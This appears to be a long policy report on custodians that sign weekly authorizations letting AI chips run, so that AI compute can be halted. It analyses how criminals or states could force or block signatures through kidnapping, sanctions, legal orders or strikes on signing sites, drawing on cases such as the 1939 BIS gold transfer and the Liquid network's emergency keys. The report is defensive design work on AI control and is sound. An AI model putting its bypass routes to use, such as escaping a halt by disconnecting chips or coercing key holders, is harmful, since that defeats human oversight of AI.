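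Official comparisons with 2025 are weak. CertiK quotes the minister as reporting 45 cases for the first half of that year, and Cryptoast's *Agressions liées aux cryptomonnaies* (2026) reports that he gave 67 for the full year. But the ministry told Comben that it has no 2025 statistics on these offences because it only began recording them in January 2026. There is also little academic research. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), which describes itself as the first comprehensive study, relied partly on ten interviews and 146 news articles.

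These figures do not provide a rate of attack that could be applied to a chip custodian's officers, because nobody knows how many people hold enough cryptocurrency to be worth attacking. The motive also differs, since a chip authorization, unlike bitcoin, is not money and is useful mainly to someone with a large cluster of chips. Ordinary criminals might be more tempted to force a halt, because they could demand a ransom to end it or bet beforehand on a fall in AI companies' shares.

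The methods used in violent crypto thefts apply to key custody better than the numbers do, especially the targeting of relatives. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports Chainalysis's finding that the share of cases in which attackers targeted family members or acquaintances rose from close to zero in 2021 to 25 to 30% by early 2026, and was over 40% in France.

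### Insiders who sell the list of targets

Attackers need to know whom to target. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that a French tax official allegedly stole and sold the names, addresses, phone numbers and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency owners. Chainalysis thinks the leak may help explain why France is so badly affected by these thefts, and Comben notes that in its records attacks surged from late November 2024, the year of the leak.

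Insiders at cryptocurrency exchanges have also misused their access to customer data. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data and demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Kraken later disclosed that insiders in its support operation had recorded screens showing client data.

These insiders supplied information but could not sign anything. A custodian should expect attackers to approach its payroll clerks, travel agents and building guards in the same way, since any of them could reveal who the officers are and where they sleep. Vetting seven officers for years makes little sense if their home addresses are kept in a personnel system that 50 people can search.

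### Making a captured officer less useful

CertiK mainly advises that no single person should be able to move everything. Custodians that require a quorum already follow this advice, but a quorum protects partly by deterring attackers, who must know about it to be deterred. The Novaks' killers apparently believed, wrongly, that the wallets held a fortune. A custodian should therefore publicize that no officer can produce an authorization alone, even if it keeps its other arrangements secret.

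The place of signing matters as much as the number of signers. Someone who breaks into a cryptocurrency owner's house may find the device and the password in the same room. Under IANA's arrangements for the DNS root key, the officers' smartcards stay in a guarded building, so a kidnapper would have to send three officers in past staff and cameras. An officer whose child is being held might still go in and behave normally. But during a halt, the officers would have no reason to be there and would have to get the staff to open the safes for a session nobody had called.

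The custodian loses much of this advantage if it lets officers release stored authorizations with secret shares kept at home, as the previous section suggested. An attacker could then threaten four officers on the same evening without going near the custodian's building.

**Dispersal.** If officers live in different places, an attacker has to run several operations at once. Spreading them across countries also limits how many any one state can reach. If a body with a 4-of-7 rule has no more than three officers in any one country, that country's police cannot assemble the four needed to sign or detain the four whose absence would prevent signing. This requires the seven officers to live in at least three countries. They then have to travel long distances, which is burdensome on a weekly schedule, unless they hold threshold shares in HSMs near their homes.

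**Delay.** A founder of a cryptocurrency project split his holdings between four institutions, each of which requires him to sign in person and then wait seven days, according to Insurance Journal's *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (2026). Withdrawing everything takes him a month. CertiK says attackers typically hold victims for a few hours to several days, so a month is longer than most criminals could manage, though states can detain people for years.

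A custodian could use the same idea by signing on Wednesday and publishing on Sunday, which gives a coerced officer four days to get free and report the coercion. The signed message has to stay locked up until Sunday. If an attacker instead wants to block authorizations, the buffer of authorizations already released provides the delay, because the attacker has to keep officers away until the buffer runs out.

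A **duress signal** is a code word or second PIN that looks like cooperation to the captor but raises an alarm elsewhere. CertiK recommends code words for families and, in its 2025 report, a decoy wallet with a small sum that the victim can surrender. Chip authorizations can't have a decoy, because anyone with the public key, including a captor, can detect a fake signature within a second.

A coerced officer can still warn colleagues before the quorum is complete. IANA's card reader offers no obvious way to do this, because every card uses the same published PIN. IANA's key management policy doesn't mention duress, though it does call for emergency procedures for when too few outside officers are available.

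If an officer's duress signal cancels the session, anyone who can frighten one officer can stop the chips, and so can an officer who mistypes. With 12 officers signing every week, there are 624 chances a year to mistype, and an error rate of one in a thousand would cancel a session roughly every 19 months. It would be safer to treat the signal as an absence. The custodian would drop that officer's contribution, call in a substitute, and quietly tell the police. The attacker would still have to reach four officers in one body.

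If the custodian randomly draws four of the seven officers shortly before each session, an attacker who has secretly coerced four officers has a 1 in 35 chance that those four will be on duty. The random draw protects only against forced signing, and only while the staff who run it are honest. Fixed terms also limit how long each officer is exposed to coercion, if departing officers visibly hand over everything a captor might want.

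Officers' relatives need protection too. If each of the 21 officers across the three bodies has four close relatives, the custodians would have 105 people to protect, including the officers. They could keep home addresses off searchable registers, brief the families, and agree in advance who answers a ransom demand. Balland's kidnappers sent their video to his colleagues, so officers should also decide beforehand whether they would ever sign to free one another, because if they would, seizing one officer could be enough to get four signatures.

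### Named or secret officers

IANA publishes the names of its outside officers and broadcasts them at work, so outsiders can check that the officers come from separate organizations, look for conflicts of interest, and notice if an officer disappears. If the names were secret, the public would have to take the custodian's word that its seven officers were independent of one another and of the government.

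The risk of violence is an argument against publishing the names of a custodian's officers, because the names would help a kidnapper identify targets. CertiK says that public identity once built trust in the cryptocurrency business but can now be a liability, and reports that founders are removing personal details from the internet.

Keeping the officers' names secret would protect them only from weaker attackers. A local gang might never learn the names, but an intelligence service could get them from travel records, tax files or a bribed clerk. It could also watch who enters the same building for each weekly session, which gives it 52 opportunities a year. Secrecy would also keep the public from learning what the stronger attackers already know.

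Publishing the names of all officers, but not their addresses or who is on duty in a given week, would keep most of the accountability. Criminals could still find officers' addresses by other means, and some good candidates would decline the job. A custodian that can't recruit on those terms could instead give the names only to auditors appointed by several governments and publish each officer's employer and nationality, though the public would then have to rely on the auditors.

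### Czechoslovakia's gold in 1939

Dispersing the officers does not help if someone coerces the body that instructs them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks, faced this in March 1939. It kept gold for Czechoslovakia's central bank in an account at the Bank of England. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March, and within days the Czechoslovak bank ordered the BIS to transfer gold to an account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order, which, according to its own history, "later transpired" to have been given under duress (BIS).

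The Bank of England's internal history gives the sequence in London:

- On 21 March the BIS asked it to move gold worth about £5.6 million from account No. 2 to account No. 17. It did so the same day, and moved a small further amount on the 22nd.
- On 22 March its governor, Montagu Norman, told colleagues that the Bank of France had proposed a joint protest to the BIS's president. Norman had declined, because he thought it wrong to put political pressure on the president.
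- By 31 March the gold had left account No. 17. About £4 million went to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the Bank sold the rest in London.

CIBUK, a campaign site, says the order was for 23.1 tonnes of gold and that soldiers threatened the Czech directors with death. The weight fits the Bank's figure of £5.6 million, which bought about 23 tonnes at the gold price of the time, but the claim about the threat needs a better source.

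The instruction was genuine in every way the BIS could check. The right directors had signed it in the right form, and a digital signature from them would also have verified. In the House of Lords that July, a speaker objected that the directors "were not free agents after the invasion" and that there were precedents for refusing such requests (Hansard (1939)). The occupation was widely reported, so the BIS could have suspected coercion without secret intelligence.

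The BIS's legal immunity then protected the coerced order. On 5 June the chancellor, Sir John Simon, told the Commons that treaty protocols of 1930 and 1936 did not allow the government to stop the Bank of England from obeying the BIS (Hansard (1939)). Britain did freeze the Czech assets it held directly, as the Auckland Star's *Czech Gold* (1939) reported. This kept the gold that the Czechs had deposited in London themselves from the occupier, but the gold they held there through the BIS was lost.

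By the time Simon spoke, the gold had been gone for more than nine weeks. He told members that the Bank didn't know whose gold it held for the BIS. According to the Bank's history, its staff had been "fairly sure" that No. 2 was a Czech account and believed that No. 17 was German. When Simon had asked on 26 May whether the Bank still held the gold, Norman had not answered.

Deadlines also helped to prevent scrutiny. On 1 June the BIS ordered a further £860,000 of sales and shipments, using gold that the Reichsbank had sent to London. This time the Bank consulted Simon, who wanted a legal opinion. The BIS asked what was causing the delay and said that payments were due the next day, so the Bank went ahead without waiting for the opinion. A custodian told that the world's chips will stop working on Monday would be under far more pressure to sign before checking.

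Britain stopped respecting the immunity when war broke out. In September the Treasury told the Bank not to act on any BIS order that might benefit the enemy, over Norman's protest that this contradicted everything the government had said in public. By October the government was prepared to direct the British directors of the BIS to oppose further transfers of Czech gold, although Simon had insisted in June that they did not represent the government. Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of gold in 1939 and 1940 and physically recovered its share only in 1982, according to Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*.

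A coerced chip authorization would expire, so an occupier would have to extract a new instruction every week or demand many at once. The treaty could also name events, such as the military occupation of the decision-maker's seat, after which the custodian must ignore new instructions and follow a default. But whatever the default, an invader who preferred it could trigger it by invading. The treaty could reduce this danger by letting the decision-maker's members reconvene elsewhere and issue instructions under a new key.

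### SWIFT and the law of its seat

A state can usually control an institution on its own territory without military force. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium with members around the world, runs the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It has long presented itself as politically neutral. In March 2012, after the European Union banned providing this service to sanctioned Iranian banks, SWIFT disconnected them within days, calling the step extraordinary and unprecedented.

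It happened again ten years later. In early March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU listed seven Russian banks and gave SWIFT ten days to cut them off. SWIFT did so on 12 March. It cut off others, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, after a further EU decision in June.

Coercion is too strong a word for these orders, which were lawful and went to a company with no treaty obligation to do otherwise. Still, the case shows how quickly a neutral service provider will refuse customers when the law of the country where it is based requires it. The closest parallel is a per-chip custodian, which could receive a list of data centres to stop licensing. A broadcast custodian would be a less attractive tool for sanctions.

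A state can also pressure an institution from abroad. In November 2018, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States restored its sanctions, although the EU had forbidden European companies to comply with them. SWIFT said it was acting to protect the stability of the financial system.

### Secret orders

Outsiders could see both disconnections, but SWIFT's cooperation with the US Treasury was secret for almost five years. After the September 2001 attacks, the Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT for payment records, which it could do because SWIFT kept copies of its messages at a data centre in Virginia. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006, and SWIFT later reorganized its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe. A custodian that puts a backup site in a second country for safety likewise allows that country's courts to seize what it keeps there.

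Courts have demanded private keys as well as records. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over the key that protected all its users' connections. The case was under seal, so the owner, Ladar Levison, could not tell his customers. He first supplied the key as 11 pages of almost unreadable print. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He did so after two days, then shut the service down.

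If the HSM never releases its key, the custodian cannot obey an order to hand it over, but a court could instead order the custodian to use the key. The US government tried something similar in 2016, when it obtained an order for Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple publicly refused, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no appeal court decided whether a company can be forced to sign software.

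British law allows the government to order a company to maintain a technical capability and forbids the company from revealing the order. In February 2025 the press reported that Apple had received such an order for access to its encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users that month and never confirmed the order.

A chip custodian might try to get around a gag order with a warrant canary, a weekly declaration that it has received no order to sign against the decision-maker's instructions. If the declarations stopped, people would infer that it had received one. Courts have hardly tested warrant canaries, and a judge might treat deliberate silence as disclosure. For broadcast authorizations, Buterin's optional proof of publication is more reliable protection, because a signature that a host state forced in secret would be useless until it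 was made public.

### What immunity covers

Buterin's scheme calls for international bodies, most of which have legal protection that SWIFT, Lavabit and Apple lack. This protection is usually modeled on the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations.

| What the convention protects | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| premises: authorities may not enter or search without consent | police surround the building; the power supply fails |
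| archives and documents, wherever they are | a spy copies them |
| property and assets: immune from lawsuits and seizure | suppliers outside stop delivering parts |
| officials: immune for what they say and do in their official capacity | police arrest them for a real or invented private offence |

Under these rules, a court in the host state could not validly order a protected body to sign, or punish an officer for refusing, which is a considerable advantage over a private company. Staff also could not claim that the law left them no choice. But the convention binds only states that have joined it, and the organization can waive immunity, so a host can press the organization's head for a waiver. The relatives of most officials get little beyond exemption from immigration rules. The HSM's manufacturer, the telephone company and cleaners employed by a contractor usually have no protection.

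A government can ignore the legal protections of an institution and its staff, and argue about them afterwards. In the late 1980s, Romania stopped one of its citizens, Dumitru Mazilu, from travelling to Geneva to present a report he was writing for the UN, and for about two years the UN could not get him out. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protected him even in his own country. More recently, the Houthi authorities in Yemen have detained dozens of UN staff and entered UN offices. Even a prompt and favourable ruling would probably come too late for a custodian with a weekly deadline.

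Immunity also bars well-meaning authorities from entering, as the BIS case shows. If someone threatened or bribed officers inside a protected building into signing during a halt, the host's police could not lawfully go in to stop them. The agreement with the host should therefore specify who can consent to entry when the organization's management is under suspicion.

### One host state, two demands

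Suppose three bodies hold keys under a 3-of-3 rule and the decision-maker has ordered a halt. The state that hosts the first body wants its own AI projects to continue, so it orders that body to keep signing. Staff who refuse may go to prison, but if they comply, the chips still won't be authorized because the other two signatures are missing. The staff can point this out publicly, which gives the host less reason to threaten them. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the host would need to win over only one more body, perhaps through an ally.

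Coercing the first body does help the host if it has already stolen the other two keys, or obtained signatures that the other bodies made in advance. The first body's refusal is then the only thing keeping the chips off, and its staff may not know this. They should therefore refuse for as long as they safely can, even when giving in looks harmless.

Now suppose that the halt is over and the host reverses its demand, forbidding the first body to sign. Under 3 of 3, every chip stops, including the host's own. The host might accept this if its rivals depended on AI more than it did, if it had plenty of older chips without the lock, or if it only meant to use the threat in a negotiation. Under 2 of 3, the other bodies would keep the chips running. The host of a per-chip custodian could do much better by forbidding licences for its rivals alone.

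The drafters could add an emergency rule that lets two of the bodies sign without the third if its staff have been kidnapped, but those two could then bypass any veto they disliked by claiming a kidnapping.

The captive body's own officers are better placed to judge whether it is still free. Suppose signing takes four of seven key shares, each held by a different officer, and four of the officers are stationed abroad. Those four can sign without headquarters if the host is forcing a refusal, and can withhold their shares if it is forcing a signature. Their terms of employment would have to let them disregard orders from a director who is no longer free. The host, with three officers already in its power, would still need to coerce only one more to force or block a signature, and it might do so by threatening an officer's relatives who live in the host country.

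## Continuity under war, sanctions and disaster

*Continuity* means keeping the people, equipment, money, communications and legal permission that signing requires. Officers who may lawfully ignore a captive director's orders still need a working HSM, a room to use it in, a bank that can pay them and a way to publish what they sign. Continuity is distinct from *neutrality*, which means not taking sides between states.

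Three bodies that every major power trusts might still be unable to keep signing if one of those powers turned against them. The International Criminal Court (ICC) presents itself as impartial, but since October 2026 it has risked losing banks and software suppliers because one government objects to its cases. A body can also keep operating without being neutral. Ukraine's government has kept most of its digital services running since 2022 while fighting a war.

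### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on the prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of that year the US government had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In August 2026 it also sanctioned the court's president and a senior trial lawyer, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026).

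American companies may not supply money, goods or technology to people under these sanctions. Firms elsewhere often comply too, because they fear losing access to US banks. Khan lost his bank accounts and his US visa, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped answering her. According to a complaint filed in New York, three judges lost their health insurance and access to their bank accounts (Asem, 2026, *'Financial death penalty'*).

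An officer with a working smartcard will still miss the session if they can't pay for a flight or enter the country where the HSM is. Both of IANA's signing sites are in the United States, so revoking a few visas would keep foreign officers away from both. Some officers might also resign rather than lose their family's health insurance over a part-time post.

The best-known episode concerns Khan's email, and accounts of it differ. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that nothing the company did had cut off its services to the court. Both could be true, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court after someone closed one official's account. A custodian should not rely on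 a single email provider to receive halt orders.

The court had depended on American technology for years. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company, for evidence-management software. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. A year later it had moved its office computers towards open-source software and made new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). Herman von Hebel, a former registrar of the court, told Justice Info that member states' refusal to let the budget grow had harmed its IT security. A custodian funded by yearly contributions could have the same trouble paying for backup equipment.

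On 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The measures cut it off from US financial services, technology companies and dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). They also freeze any assets it has under US jurisdiction. Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law academic at the University of Reading, had predicted that court-wide sanctions would "bring things to a halt". The Treasury exempted some software, telecommunications and pension payments and gave other business until early April 2027 to wind down, so it is too early to say how well the court's preparations will work.

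The European Union could respond with its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option". SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 even though the statute was in force. A European bank that has to choose between a fine in Europe and exclusion from the dollar system may well choose the fine.

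Thorne also says that the prosecutor's office worked more slowly for the first few months of 2025 while staff assessed what the sanctions allowed. The delay did not end the investigations. A custodian with a weekly deadline could take that long to consult its lawyers only if it had already released or stored a few months' worth of authorizations.

### ICANN's licences and Ukraine's request

ICANN, the non-profit responsible for the DNS root key, has the opposite problem. As a Californian corporation, it must apply US sanctions to others. ICANN tells applicants in *What legal compliance requirements should an applicant be aware of?* that it may not provide most services to residents or governments of sanctioned countries without US authorization. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, has granted ICANN such licences before but can refuse.

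An ICANN working group's draft, *Recommendations Regarding OFAC and Related Sanctions Issues* (2017), urged ICANN to pursue a general licence, a standing exemption for the business of running the domain name system. ICANN's *Work Stream 2* lists that work as still in progress, with a target of mid-2026, almost nine years after the draft. Sanctions can also spread beyond the firms they bind. The draft cites two registrars, in Curaçao and Turkey, whose customer agreements applied US sanctions. Both agreements also used Mumbai time, which suggests the firms had copied the text without reading it closely.

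A per-chip custodian incorporated in the United States would probably need a licence to serve a data centre in a sanctioned country. The Treasury could then stop a rival's chips by declining to issue the licence, without making any threat. A broadcast custodian has no customer accounts to close, but its lawyers would still have to determine whether publishing a message that sanctioned owners can use counts as providing them with a service.

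ICANN's conduct in 2022 is better evidence about neutrality. On 28 February, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, it received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, asking it to revoke Russia's country-code domains, such as .ru, arrange for security certificates issued for them to be revoked, and shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive refused on 2 March (Marby, 2022). *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (Neylon, 2022) quotes his explanation that ICANN's work on country domains consists mainly of validating requests from authorized parties. On 1 March, David Conrad, a former ICANN technology chief, had told network engineers in a message titled *Ukraine request yikes* (Conrad, 2022) that ICANN doesn't work the way Ukraine hoped. He allowed for one exception, a court or executive order in ICANN's own jurisdiction.

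So ICANN can resist a sympathetic government when no law compels it to act. This offers limited reassurance for chips, because ICANN had no agreed procedure for disconnecting a country, whereas a chip custodian would exist to be able to stop chips. ICANN also stayed neutral by leaving the Russian domains alone, but an authorization custodian can't stay neutral by doing nothing, because the chips would then stop. Signing and refusing would both affect a war, and each side could call the decision it disliked a hostile act.

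### What a state could cut off

The inputs differ greatly in how soon their loss would stop a signature.

| Input | How a state could cut it off | When signing would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| officers and staff | arrests, revoked visas, closed borders | next session |
| building, electricity | police cordon, disconnection, bombing | next session |
| legal permission | refusing a licence, cancelling the agreement with the host | next session, if staff obey |
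| email and office software | an order to the supplier | at once for halt orders; later for signing |
| salaries, rent, insurance | frozen accounts, a ban on using a currency | after weeks or months |
| HSMs and spare parts | export bans, pressure on the manufacturer | when a device fails |
| delivery to the chips | blocked websites, cut cables | at once for per-chip licences; for a broadcast, only if every channel fails |

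A broadcast custodian can make its signing room almost independent of the outside world. The room needs an HSM, an offline computer, enough officers and a generator. Cloud software, foreign currency and a working website help the institution run, but signing one line of text requires none of them. A per-chip custodian can't isolate its signing this way because it has to stay online.

### Copies abroad

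Estonia borders Russia and keeps some of its state records only in digital form. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases on Estonian-owned servers in a Luxembourg government data centre, which it calls a data embassy. The 1961 Vienna Convention protects embassies but was not written for data centres with no diplomats in them, so the two countries signed a separate treaty. The treaty bars Luxembourg's authorities from entering the premises without Estonia's consent and exempts the servers and data from search and seizure.

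A custodian could put a second signing site abroad on the same terms, but the treaty would bind only the host. It would not oblige an American manufacturer to repair an HSM there, or protect the building from a missile. The treaty would also have to name who could give consent if invaders occupied the custodian's home country. Otherwise the host might receive a properly signed request from officials acting under duress, as the Bank for International Settlements did over the Czechoslovak gold in 1939.

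Ukraine had much less time to prepare. Its rules required many state databases to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. Within days Amazon was flying in suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials filled with population, land and tax records for transfer to data centres abroad. Microsoft, which also helped, reported that one of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre.

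Copying the data took days once the law allowed it, so the law could easily have prevented the transfer. A custodian should therefore settle its legal permissions in peacetime. A hurried move is also riskier for signing keys than for a database, which can be copied again if the first copy is bad. A key copied carelessly may be stolen or, as at eMudhra, replaced by a weak one without anyone noticing.

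Ukraine's records were safer from Russian missiles with American companies, but the US government could order those companies to stop serving a customer. Ukraine had good reason to accept that risk in 2022. If a body meant to be independent of every major power did the same, it would be taking on the kind of dependence that the ICC has spent more than a year trying to escape.

### Drone strikes on cloud sites

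Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike soon damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Amazon said that two sites had been "directly struck" and that a drone had come down near the other. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), the company reported structural damage and disrupted power, and warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

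Engineers usually place data centres far enough apart that a single fire, flood or power cut won't disable them all. These three data centres were in two countries, but one attacker could reach them all on the same morning. A custodian therefore has to consider who could reach each site, with weapons or with legal orders, as well as how far apart the sites are. IANA's two sites are on opposite sides of the United States, so they are well protected against earthquakes, but both are under the same government.

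### How many sites, officers and devices

Suppose each signing site is unavailable in 2% of weeks, about one week a year, for ordinary reasons such as a jammed safe, and that sites fail independently. A custodian can keep the whole key at each site or split the key among the sites with a threshold scheme. The last two columns show the chance of missing at least one weekly session in a year.

| Arrangement | Sites needed to sign, by the custodian or an attacker | All sites intact | After losing one site for good |
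|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites, whole key at each | 1 | 2.1% | 65% |
| 3 sites, whole key at each | 1 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| 3 sites, key split 2 of 3 | 2 | 6.0% | 88% |
| 4 sites, key split 2 of 4 | 2 | 0.16% | 6.0% |
| 5 sites, key split 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.40% | 11% |

Two sites are tolerable in peacetime but not in a war, when the custodian could lose one and have to rely on the other every week. Three sites that each hold the whole key are the most reliable, but a government that took over one of them, along with its officers, could sign authorizations on its own.

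Splitting the key prevents that. Of the two larger arrangements, 2 of 4 misses fewer sessions, but if the front line in a war leaves two sites on each side, each pair can sign without the other, so neither side can halt the chips. Under 3 of 5, at most one side has enough sites to sign. 3 of 5 is therefore the better choice for a scheme meant to make halting possible, with a few weeks of released or stored authorizations to cover missed sessions.

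The same rule determines the number of jurisdictions. If the world divides into two hostile blocs, neither should have three of the five sites, because three sites are enough to sign and losing three prevents signing. Each bloc should therefore have at most two sites, with at least one outside both. The site outside both blocs may be the hardest to find, because a country there may be less able to defend it.

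Splitting the key between sites also solves a staffing problem. The previous section recommended spreading officers across countries so that no police force could assemble a quorum, but officers who live abroad can't reach a site when borders close. If each site holds only one share, its officers can all live nearby, because coercing all of them yields only one of the three shares needed to sign. With five officers at each of five sites, any three of whom can use their site's share, a custodian needs 25 officers. Under a 3-of-3 rule, losing any one custodian stops the chips, so all three need this full setup, for a total of 75 officers and 15 guarded rooms. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the custodians could cover for one another, and each could manage with less.

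Spare HSMs have to last until the custodian can find another supplier. IANA needed three and a half years to replace a manufacturer that left the market, even though it could buy from anyone, so four years is a reasonable target for a custodian under sanctions. If each device has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a site with two has a 3.4% chance of losing both within four years. A third device reduces that to 0.6%. These figures again assume independent failures, so at least one of the three should come from a different manufacturer.

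### Getting a short message to the chips

A broadcast authorization is easy to deliver even when the internet is down. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long, or 128 characters in hexadecimal. An announcer on shortwave radio could read one aloud in just over two minutes at one character a second, and the signatures of three bodies in under seven. Newspapers could print the signatures, and embassies, amateur radio operators and satellite companies could relay them. The channel doesn't need to be secure or trustworthy, because the chip rejects any signature with a wrong character. The custodian should arrange several such channels in advance and make sure that data centres know where to find them.

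A quantum-resistant ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes long and would take about 80 minutes to send at the same speed. People could still send it by satellite or on paper, but few would copy its 4,840 characters correctly by ear. Per-chip licences are much harder to deliver because data has to travel both ways, so cutting a country's cables would soon halt its chips unless couriers or satellite links could take over.

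### When a signer disappears

Good preparation lowers the risk of permanently losing a signing body but can't remove it. Under a 3-of-3 rule, that loss would stop the chips permanently. Drafters have proposed three kinds of remedy in other systems, and each changes who would benefit from destroying a signer.

| Remedy | What happens when one body vanishes | Who gains by disabling a body |
|---|---|---|
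| reserve key | a successor signs in its place | anyone who can influence the successor |
| lower quorum after a delay | two signatures are enough after, say, four weeks | anyone who already has the other two signatures |
| automatic continuation | the chips run without a signature | anyone who wants them to run |

The last two rules don't work if the chip has to apply them, because a chip can't tell whether the custodian no longer exists or the owner has unplugged the network cable. With automatic continuation, any owner could escape a halt by disconnecting. With a lower quorum after a delay, one body's veto would last only four weeks, because the chip receives no signature from that body whether it has refused or been bombed. Asking the body to publish a signed refusal doesn't help, because the owner can keep the refusal from reaching the chip.

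The chip therefore needs a positive message from someone, so every workable remedy consists of a reserve key and a rule about when its holders may use it. People would apply that rule, and unlike a circuit, they can read the news, telephone the missing organization and wait for its officers to appear.

The strongest argument against a reserve is that it gives attackers a reason to disable a signer. Forcing a body to sign requires its officers' cooperation, while disabling it may take one drone. If the third body were blocking authorization during a halt, a government that wanted its chips running again could destroy the body's sites and ask the reserve to take over.

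A reserve also removes a motive for attack. While the chips are running, the likely attacker wants to stop them, and has no reason to bomb a custodian whose replacement can sign before the existing authorizations run out. A reserve makes an attack useful during a halt, when the likely attacker wants the chips running again.

Drafters could limit the reserve holders to continuing the last valid decision. The reserve could not sign if the decision-maker had ordered a halt before the body disappeared, or if the body had announced a refusal. An attacker who expected a halt could still strike a week before the order, so the reserve's power should end after perhaps three months unless the decision-maker renews it, which would limit what the attacker gains. Signing should also require a broad quorum of holders, such as seven of nine people from rival states, because a reserve that is easier to corrupt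 than the bodies it replaces becomes the obvious target.

### Liquid's emergency keys

The Liquid network has used a fallback of this kind since 2018. Its users deposit bitcoin and receive tokens that they can move faster. Fifteen companies each keep one key in an HSM, and eleven must sign to release the deposits. Losing five keys would lock up the deposits forever, so Blockstream, which developed Liquid, holds three emergency keys offline. Any two of them can move the deposits once a timer has run out.

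The timer is part of the Bitcoin system. Each new deposit starts a 28-day timer, which the Liquid network restarts by sending the money back to itself. If all fifteen companies stopped responding, the oldest timers would begin to expire after seven days and the last after 28, according to Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?*.

In June 2020 the emergency keys became usable although the network was working normally. The HSMs and the servers were set to different timer lengths, so the network sometimes restarted the timers shortly after they expired instead of before. Back (2020), writing for Blockstream in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue*, acknowledged that one deposit of 870 bitcoin, worth about $8 million, was exposed for 40 minutes. James Prestwich, the developer who made the exposure public, said it lasted about an hour, according to CoinDesk's *Blockstream's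 Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*. During that time, two keys belonging to one company could have moved the bitcoin, which normally takes eleven companies. Back says nobody had ever touched the emergency keys.

Blockstream had known about the fault but gave the repair low priority while deposits were small. The pandemic later made the repair almost impossible, because updating the HSMs requires hands-on access to each device. The company changed the servers' software instead, so that the emergency keys would start to work after seven days of an outage rather than 14. A similar fault in a timer built into chips would be permanent.

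Liquid had a much more serious failure on 6 September 2026, and its emergency keys did not help. A software bug allowed someone to create about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them and then redeem them. At least eleven HSMs approved the withdrawal, worth about $320 million, or 95% of the deposits. *Liquid hack* (Narula, 2026) notes that nobody had compromised a signing key. *Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026) attributes the failure to all fifteen companies running the same validation code, which led honest signers to make the same mistake. The signers approved two more batches of withdrawals over the next two and a half hours. The recipients, who described themselves as well-meaning hackers, later returned 3,400 bitcoin, according to the cryptocurrency exchange LCX.

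Liquid's operators then paused the network. The timers keep running during a deliberate pause just as they would during a disaster, so a pause of more than a week would have begun to make the emergency keys usable unless the companies kept restarting the timers. This would be a basic flaw in an authorization key scheme, which is meant to allow long deliberate pauses. The comparison is limited because Liquid's emergency keys exist to return money to its owners, which nearly everyone involved wants, whereas the parties to a chip treaty may disagree about whether the chips should run at all.

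### Whether chips should stop in a war

A war could silence the custodian, or the decision-maker that instructs it, when nobody has decided anything about AI. The treaty has to specify what happens then. Let *p* be the probability that such a silence coincides with a danger that would justify a halt. Let *D* be the harm from letting dangerous AI run through the silence, and *H* the harm from a needless halt of the same length. Halting by default does less expected harm if

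*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

If *p* is 2%, *D* must be at least 49 times *H*. War probably raises *p*, because governments in a hurry to use AI may skip safety tests. It also raises *H*, because hospitals, transport and air defence would lose computing when they most needed it.

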